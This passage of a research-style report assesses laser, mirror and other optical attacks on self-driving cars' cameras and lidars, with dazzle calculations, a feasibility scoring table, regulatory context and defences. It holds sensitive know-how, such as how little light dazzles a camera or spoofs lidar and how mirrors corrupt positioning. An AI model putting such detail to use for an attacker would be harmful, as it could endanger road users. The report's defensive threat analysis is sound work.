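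Detecting a jamming attack on a lidar is easier than recovering the data it hides. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) argues that the corrupted point cloud no longer contains enough information to rebuild the scene. It therefore proposes using the full shape of the returning light signal, before the lidar reduces it to points. This could let a car keep driving during an attack, but it needs a lidar that records the full signal.

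### Were the lasers safe for people?

In the 2025 road tests, everyone the attack laser might have reached wore protective goggles. The team had exclusive use of the road and kept other people away. It did not publish a nominal ocular hazard distance (NOHD) or compare the beam with the maximum permissible exposure (MPE), so the use of goggles as a precaution does not show that the beam was dangerous.

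The beam's width gives a rough idea of the risk to people's eyes. The team lists a diameter of 60 centimetres for each of its two beams. If that was the width at the car and the light was evenly spread, a pupil 7 millimetres wide would collect about one part in 7,000 of each beam. Each beam left the device through a lens about 5 centimetres wide, so a pupil right next to it would collect about one part in 50. A bystander near the laser would therefore be at much greater risk than someone in the target car.

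### What has worked outside the laboratory

The table compares the hardest test with real light, the evidence on combined sensors, and tests on a vehicle that was driving itself.

| Effect | Hardest test with real light | Combined with other sensors | Vehicle driving itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dazzling a camera | Laboratory, up to 2 metres | Not tested | Not tested |
| Changing a traffic light's colour | Moving vehicle, more than 40 metres | Not tested | No road test |
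| Making software misread a sign | Outdoors, moving vehicle | Not tested | No road test |
| Hiding an obstacle, lidar without fingerprinting | 60 kilometres an hour, laser up to 110 metres away | Simulation only | Collision at 5 kilometres an hour, at night |
| Hiding an obstacle, lidar with fingerprinting | 60 kilometres an hour, but no clear effect 20 to 30 metres from the pedestrian | Simulation only | Not tested |
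| Creating an obstacle, lidar with predictable timing | 60 kilometres an hour | Simulation only | Stopped from 15 kilometres an hour, at night |
| Creating an obstacle of a chosen shape, lidar with randomised timing | Failed | Simulations assume it is possible | Not tested |

The evidence is strongest for hiding an obstacle from a lidar that doesn't use fingerprinting. This attack has worked at a realistic distance and speed, and a similar test caused a collision. The main gap in the evidence is that there has been no real test on a vehicle that compares its lidar with cameras and radar. The simulations suggest that this comparison often fails, but they test detection programs alone, without the checks a complete robotaxi would make before deciding to drive on.

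The evidence on daylight is also incomplete. Daylight weakened the removal attack at 5 metres, and the tests on a self-driving vehicle took place only at night. Daylight is unlikely to rule out an attack, since a stronger laser could make up for the sunlight, but the success rate at night can't be assumed to hold at noon.

Attacks on cameras have fooled recognition software about traffic lights and signs in tests with moving vehicles. However, the attack meant to make a red light register as green failed at least 70% of the time, and the sign attack works only on cameras that let infrared through. Dazzling a camera needs the least equipment but has been tested the least, although given the physics there is little doubt that it works at a distance. Experiments have not measured how often a dazzled car stops safely.

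## How far do these limits narrow the attacks a vehicle maker must plan for?

The law and eye-safety limits are weak reasons for a vehicle maker to leave laser attacks out of its threat model. Aiming a laser at a car is illegal, but some people ignore the law, and light well within the eye's safety limit can dazzle a camera or produce a false lidar echo. Keeping a beam on a moving vehicle and misleading several of its sensors at once are much harder, and these difficulties do narrow the threat.

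### Whom does each limit bind?

The law probably prevents a good deal of casual misuse, so fewer people attack vehicles, but it doesn't limit what an attacker can do. It does little to stop a teenager on a footbridge who has never heard of the offence, or a determined attacker in a dark field.

Eye-safety rules do not restrain an attacker who is willing to injure somebody. *Driverless Vehicles and LIDAR* (Felix, Economou and Knowles, 2015), written when Britain was about to allow driverless cars on public roads, examined the risk of an extreme case in which somebody disguises an offensive laser as the lidar of an ordinary automated vehicle.

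Researchers follow safety rules, so their results may understate what a reckless person could achieve. More laser power would help an attacker most where the beam in a published attack was too weak, as in sunshine or at long range, and much less where the beam missed the sensor or the lidar rejected the false pulses. But a reckless person is unlikely to have a research team's skill, so the published results could also overstate the threat from most attackers.

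Eye-safety rules constrain the defender more than the attacker, because a lidar maker has to keep its pulses within them. Only the physical limits, such as beam spread, apply to both.

### Is eye-safe light enough to dazzle a camera?

A 5 milliwatt green laser pointer with a divergence of 1 milliradian delivers about 2.5 watts per square metre at 50 metres. This is a tenth of the maximum permissible exposure (MPE) but enough to cause flash-blindness.

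Cameras have no single equivalent of these limits, because their lenses and sensors differ so much. Ritt (2019), in *Laser Safety Calculations for Imaging Sensors*, worked out how to calculate one for a particular camera. He measures dazzle by the share of the picture's width that the bright spot covers, since a spot of a few pixels rarely matters. The irradiance at the lens that just begins to saturate the sensor is:

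E = E_sat × 16 × λ² × F⁴ / (π² × T × f²)

E_sat is the irradiance that saturates the sensor itself, λ the wavelength, F the lens's f-number, T the fraction of light the lens transmits, and f its focal length.

An invented but plausible car camera might have a 6 millimetre f/2 lens that transmits 90% of the light, and a sensor that saturates at 0.2 watts per square metre, like Peng and colleagues' camera at an exposure of a hundredth of a second. The threshold for saturating its first pixels would be less than a millionth of a watt per square metre, measured at the lens. The pointer's light at 50 metres is more than a million times that threshold.

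A larger spot takes far more light. Two effects spread the beam across the picture: diffraction at the edge of the lens opening, and scattering from slightly rough glass surfaces. For spots much wider than the focused beam, Ritt's equation simplifies to:

E = (4 × E_sat × F² / (π × T)) / (λ × F / (π³ × f × Θ³) + N × b × (100 × Θ)^s)

Θ is the angular radius of the dazzled area in radians, and N is the number of lens surfaces. The values b and s describe how strongly the surfaces scatter light and how quickly the scattered light fades with angle. The table uses the two ends of the typical ranges Ritt gives for b and s. Its other assumptions are six lens elements and a picture 1,920 pixels wide, with each pixel 3 micrometres across.

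| Part of the picture's width lost | Lens that scatters strongly | Lens that scatters weakly |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 0.4 watts per square metre | 21 watts per square metre |
| Half | 2.3 watts per square metre | 2,700 watts per square metre |

At 50 metres, the pointer could hide half the picture's width with the poorer lens. With the better lens, it would make a spot about 2.7 degrees across, or one-twentieth of the width, which is still enough to hide a person standing beside the laser. The calculation leaves out the windscreen and any dirt, both of which would enlarge the spot. But cameras use shorter exposures in daylight. An exposure of a thousandth of a second would raise every value in the table tenfold, and the pointer would then cover less than a tenth of the width even with the poorer lens.

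Published measurements vary widely too. *Invisible CMOS Camera Dazzling for Conducting Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* reports clear dazzle in a laptop camera from a 5 milliwatt beam about 3.5 millimetres wide, or roughly 520 watts per square metre. The paper cites 500 watts per square metre as the minimum average during the exposure of each row of pixels, 200 times what the pointer delivers at 50 metres. For shorter pulses, it cites a minimum peak of 1 watt per square metre. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a pulse's peak cannot be lower than its average.

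Part of the disagreement probably comes from how dazzle is defined. According to the same work, the width of the saturated area grows roughly with the cube root of the irradiance, so at one two-hundredth of the irradiance the area is still about one-sixth as wide. A camera that is severely dazzled at 500 watts per square metre can therefore lose a useful part of its picture at 2.5 watts per square metre.

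No one appears to have published dazzle thresholds for current car cameras behind real windscreens. Many of these cameras combine long and short exposures to cope with tunnels and low sun, which should also make them harder to dazzle. We know from physics that eye-safe light can disturb a camera, but a maker has to measure how much of the picture its own camera would lose.

### Could eye-safe light damage a camera?

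*Learning to See Through Dazzle* (2024) and later work by Peng and colleagues both put the threshold for possible damage at about a million times the saturation level. Taken literally, this figure would make a cheap pointer a serious threat. The example lens concentrates light about 4 million times at the centre of the spot, so the pointer at 50 metres would produce about 11 million watts per square metre on the sensor, or about 55 million times saturation.

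The figure seems too cautious to use as a damage threshold. The same lens would focus direct sunlight to between 2 and 3 million watts per square metre, which is also more than a million times saturation, yet cameras are generally not damaged when pointed briefly at the sun. The ratio also changes with the camera's settings, because a longer exposure lowers the saturation level but does not make the silicon easier to burn.

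*Fresnel Diffraction Model for Laser Dazzling Spots*, by contrast, notes that damaging a sensor is often difficult without a powerful short-pulse laser. A pointer at road distances therefore seems unlikely to destroy a car's camera, but complying with the eye-safety limit does not guarantee that the camera will survive.

For the eye, the danger zone always starts at the laser and ends at the nominal ocular hazard distance (NOHD). But Ritt (2023), in *Laser Safety*, found that a camera may be safe close to a laser and at risk farther away. Close to the laser, the narrow beam fills only part of the lens, which then focuses it to a broader and weaker spot. In his example, the camera's damage limit rises steeply as the distance shrinks from about 40 metres to 4. A maker that tests a camera only at close range might therefore miss the worst case.

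### Is eye-safe light enough to deceive a lidar?

Creating a single false echo takes very little light. A typical lidar has to detect echoes containing only about three billionths of the outgoing pulse's energy, such as those from a dark surface 100 metres away. If another laser sent a pulse of equal energy straight at the lidar, spread evenly over a circle 60 centimetres wide, a receiver of 10 square centimetres would collect about 0.35% of it, roughly a million times the energy of that faint echo. A pulse far weaker than the lidar's own would therefore be enough, and it would be safe for eyes because the lidar's own pulses are.

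Hiding an obstacle takes a great many pulses, so the average power is much higher. It is unknown whether the researchers who hid a pedestrian from a moving car could have done so within the MPE. The lidar's randomised timing and pulse fingerprinting hinder an attacker much more than eye-safety limits do.

### From a disturbed sensor to a crash

Disturbing a sensor is easier than making a car do something in particular. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues found that of 59 kinds of attack on object detection or positioning, researchers had tested only 4 against a system that combined sensors. Many of the others might fail on a vehicle whose camera still detects objects that its lidar has lost.

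The survey identifies several further obstacles. Errors close to the car matter most but are the hardest to create, because a real object nearby would produce many lidar points and fill more of a camera's picture, which gives the software more detail to recognise it by. A misread traffic sign matters only in certain places, such as a junction with cross traffic.

Complete driving systems also contain ordinary safeguards that laboratory versions leave out. Baidu's Apollo, for example, smooths the paths of other vehicles before predicting their movement, and may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. An attack that works on a prediction program tested by itself might have no effect on Apollo.

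Software can also add weaknesses, such as sensitivity to delay. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar readings in recorded street data by one second, a program that combined lidar with cameras missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. An attacker might cause such a delay by overloading the lidar's software with false points, which would not need precise placement. The test used no laser, so it does not show that such an attack would work on the road.

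### Attacks that need no laser

A maker that ruled out laser attacks would still have to plan for mirrors. In *MirrorDrift*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary full-length mirror to make vehicles miscalculate their position. When a lidar pulse hits a mirror, it bounces to another object and returns by the same route. The lidar then records a point behind the mirror, where nothing exists. Pulse fingerprinting doesn't prevent this, because the pulse is the lidar's own.

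In simulations, the team used a computer to choose the mirror's position and swung the mirror from side to side so that the false points kept moving. The average position errors ranged from 2.3 to 3.3 metres across three positioning programs, about six times as large as with a randomly placed mirror. Outdoors, the team put a fingerprinting lidar, the Hesai AT128, on an electric wheelchair and moved the mirror by hand. The errors rose to between 3.5 and 6 metres. According to an earlier study the team cites, an error of 0.74 metres is enough to take a car out of its lane on a motorway, and 0.29 metres on a city street.

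The attack has a short range. In simulation, most of the advantage of careful placement disappeared once the mirror was more than about 3 metres from the vehicle's path. The attacker must also know the route in advance, and wind made the motorised version too unsteady to use outdoors. These limits matter less for a delivery robot on a fixed route or a shuttle in a narrow street. The wheelchair test measured position errors in recorded data, so it did not show how a vehicle would have steered.

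*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) describes software designed to remove the false obstacles that mirrors can also create. It looks for three signs of false points: they lie in the directions the mirror covers, appear behind an opaque surface, and are dim because the light has hit the mirror twice. In nine recordings of a real vehicle approaching a mirror at about 8 kilometres an hour, the software removed 96% of the false points and kept 99.99% of all other points. Two earlier defences against laser spoofing missed all 191 false objects tested.

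The driving tests were simulated. Without the software, the car stopped for the false obstacle in all 20 runs. In five further runs with a second car following, the second car hit the first every time. With the software, there were no stops or collisions. However, in some simulated drives at 35 kilometres an hour, the false obstacle appeared in too few scans for the software to remove it. Bouferroum and colleagues also exclude moving mirrors, so their results do not cover the swinging mirror in *MirrorDrift*.

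Other substitutes for lasers are just as simple. Zhang and colleagues' survey includes attacks that use projectors, stickers and cardboard, and one in which a single roadside torch corrupted the map a camera system was building. A law or product rule about lasers covers none of these. A maker that defends only against laser light will miss problems that other objects can cause.

### What rules must vehicle makers follow?

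The main international standard for vehicle cybersecurity is ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, which covers a vehicle's whole life. It is voluntary, but many makers use it to satisfy UN Regulation 155, which is binding in the countries that apply it. In the European Union, the regulation has covered all new cars since July 2024. A maker must show that it has a system for managing cyber risks, assess the risks to each type of vehicle, and monitor attacks after sale. An annex lists threats to consider, such as forged satellite navigation messages. The maker must also consider any other relevant risk, so it cannot leave out lidar spoofing just because the annex does not list it.

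The United States does not apply UN Regulation 155 and has no federal vehicle safety standard for cybersecurity. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) relies on voluntary guidance, last updated in 2022. This guidance is more explicit about attacks using light than the UN regulation is, and advises makers to consider camera blinding and lidar jamming and spoofing. China made cybersecurity requirements mandatory for new vehicle types in January 2026.

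These rules concern deliberate attacks. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but cannot cope with its surroundings, such as when a camera loses a pedestrian in low sun. The standard expressly excludes cybersecurity threats and eye injuries from a lidar's beam. A white patch in a camera image therefore falls under ISO 21448 if the sun caused it and under ISO/SAE 21434 if an attacker did, although the car may be unable to tell the difference. A maker can meet both standards with the same response, much of which is already needed to cope with sunlight.

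Rules on automated driving focus more on how a vehicle handles impaired sensors than on what impaired them. UN Regulation 157 already requires automated lane-keeping systems to detect conditions that shorten their sensors' range and to compensate, for example by slowing down. WP.29, the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations, set June 2026 as its target for a global regulation on automated driving systems. The draft would require makers to present a structured argument, with evidence, that their vehicles are safe, and to monitor the vehicles in use.

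In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for automated vehicles. The principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. This standard can be used to judge how a vehicle responds to a laser attack. A careful driver who is suddenly dazzled slows down and tries not to swerve, so an automated vehicle that carries on at full speed with a blinded camera would not meet the standard.

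### Rating two attacks

Under ISO/SAE 21434, a maker rates the feasibility of each attack as high, medium, low or very low. In one method the standard allows, the maker adds up scores for five factors: the time an attacker needs, their expertise, their knowledge of the vehicle, their window of opportunity and their equipment. A higher total means a more difficult attack. In the standard's example scale, a total of up to 13 gives high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

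The table uses that scale to score two attacks on a moving car. The cruder attack dazzles a camera with a laser pointer, and the more precise one hides a pedestrian from a lidar. The scores are illustrative, and a maker would base its own on tests of its vehicle.

| Factor | Dazzling a camera | Hiding a pedestrian: first team to do it | Hiding a pedestrian: skilled person copying published work |
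|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A day or less: 0 | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | None: 0 | Several experts: 8 | One expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the vehicle | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specially built: 7 | Specially built: 7 |
| Total | 4 | 39 | 21 |
| Feasibility | High | Very low | Low |

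The lidar attack's rating depends heavily on what others have already done. If somebody sold a ready-made device, a buyer with moderate skill might need only a week and no inside knowledge. That would lower the total to about 12 and raise the feasibility to high. Keyless cars became easier to steal in a similar way when criminals began selling devices that relay the key's signal. A maker therefore has to revise its ratings as tools and publications appear, even if the vehicle has not changed.

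Legality is not one of the five factors, and the law has at most a small indirect effect. A ban might make a strong pointer harder to obtain than standard equipment, which would add 4 points. The total for dazzling a camera would then be 8, which is still high feasibility. Heavy policing could narrow the window of opportunity at one junction, but not on every road.

Eye-safety limits do not make an attack less feasible either, because an attacker can ignore them. The danger to eyes can, however, raise the harm rating, which the maker assesses separately. A beam aimed at a car's camera may also dazzle a cyclist or the driver behind, and an infrared beam may injure somebody who never sees it.

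The maker then combines feasibility with harm to get a risk value from 1 to 5. In the standard's example matrix, a highly feasible attack with moderate consequences scores 3, as does a low-feasibility attack with severe consequences. Dazzling a camera and hiding a pedestrian could therefore deserve equal priority, provided the dazzled car reliably slows down and stops somewhere safe. If the car might instead hit someone, the consequences become severe and the risk value of dazzling rises to 5, so the car's response to a blinded camera can matter more than the laser's strength.

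The choice of rating method also affects the result. The standard allows a simpler method that rates feasibility by how the attacker reaches the vehicle, from high for an attack over the internet to very low for one that needs physical access. A laser fits this scale poorly because the attacker must be nearby but never touches the car. A maker that counted a laser attack as physical access would rate the crude attack far too low.

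### Detecting the problem and responding safely

A vehicle can often detect a sensor problem without identifying its cause. A large white area in a camera image, a sudden loss of lidar points in one direction and a burst of scattered points are warning signs. The vehicle should treat the affected area as unknown. If its software treats missing points as empty road, an attacker can hide a pedestrian by removing the lidar points that show them.

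Better hardware can preserve more of the image. An ordinary laser filter blocks only certain wavelengths, but Ritt notes that lasers are sold at almost every visible wavelength. He describes research on adjustable filters and on pairs of cameras that use different parts of the spectrum, so that one still works when a laser dazzles the other. The lens mask in *Learning to See Through Dazzle* would cut a laser's peak irradiance on the sensor a thousandfold while leaving the rest of the scene almost as bright. In the example camera, the pointer at 50 metres would still saturate some pixels, so the mask would mainly help to prevent damage and leave more of the image usable by software.

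Comparing sensors helps most when no single light source can disturb them all. Radar uses radio waves, and wheel sensors measure movement without sensing the car's surroundings. Nagata and colleagues recommend satellite positioning, wheel sensors or a second lidar as checks against mirrors. But Khan and colleagues warn that attackers can also target the software that reconciles the sensors. When the sensors' readings conflict, the car should therefore drive more cautiously, even if it sometimes brakes unnecessarily.

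The rear-end collisions in the mirror simulations show why a maker cannot just program the car to stop dead. The median halt lasted less than a second, but the following driver had no reason to expect it. A safer response is to slow gradually, warn the traffic behind, and use the remaining sensors to reach a place where the car can stop. An emergency stop in the lane makes sense only when the car's sensors can no longer detect whether the road ahead is clear.

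Even when robotaxis stop safely, an attacker who can make them pull over can block a street or cost the operator money, as the man who threw eggs in Denver did without a laser. The maker can reduce this problem by letting a car drive on slowly if its other sensors still work. The car should also record the event, because a fleet operator that receives several reports of sudden glare from the same junction can reroute its cars and call the police.

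A vehicle maker does not need to plan separately for attacks that darken street lamps or disable traffic signals. Many roads are unlit and signals sometimes lose power, so an automated vehicle must already cope with both.

### Are laser attacks too rare to matter?

A sceptic could reasonably argue for spending the money elsewhere. There appears to be no confirmed malicious laser attack on an automated vehicle in service. Precise spoofing takes expertise and custom equipment, and someone who wants to injure a pedestrian has many easier ways to do it. Such spoofing also affects one car at a time, whereas a remote software attack might reach a whole fleet.

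These points justify giving precise lidar spoofing a lower priority than remote hacking, but not ignoring it. The absence of known cases is weak evidence that the risk is low. A maker can fix most software weaknesses with an update, but a lidar without fingerprinting may stay on the road for a decade, long enough for somebody to turn a laboratory attack into a product.

The sceptic's argument is much weaker for dazzling. Dazzling a camera requires no expertise, and people already do it to human drivers. The sun also dazzles cameras on any clear evening, so a maker has to solve the problem even if nobody ever points a laser at its cars. The extra cost of planning for an attacker is mostly the cost of testing, which involves shining lasers of several colours at the camera from different distances and checking that the car slows down in time.

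To guard against spoofing, a sensible maker would choose a lidar with randomised timing and fingerprinting the next time it selects one, and test the complete vehicle instead of relying on the data sheet. It would also follow new research. A special defence against one published attack is harder to justify, because a slightly different attack may defeat it. Money spent on comparing sensor readings and stopping safely also helps when a mirror, a dirty lens or a broken part causes the problem.
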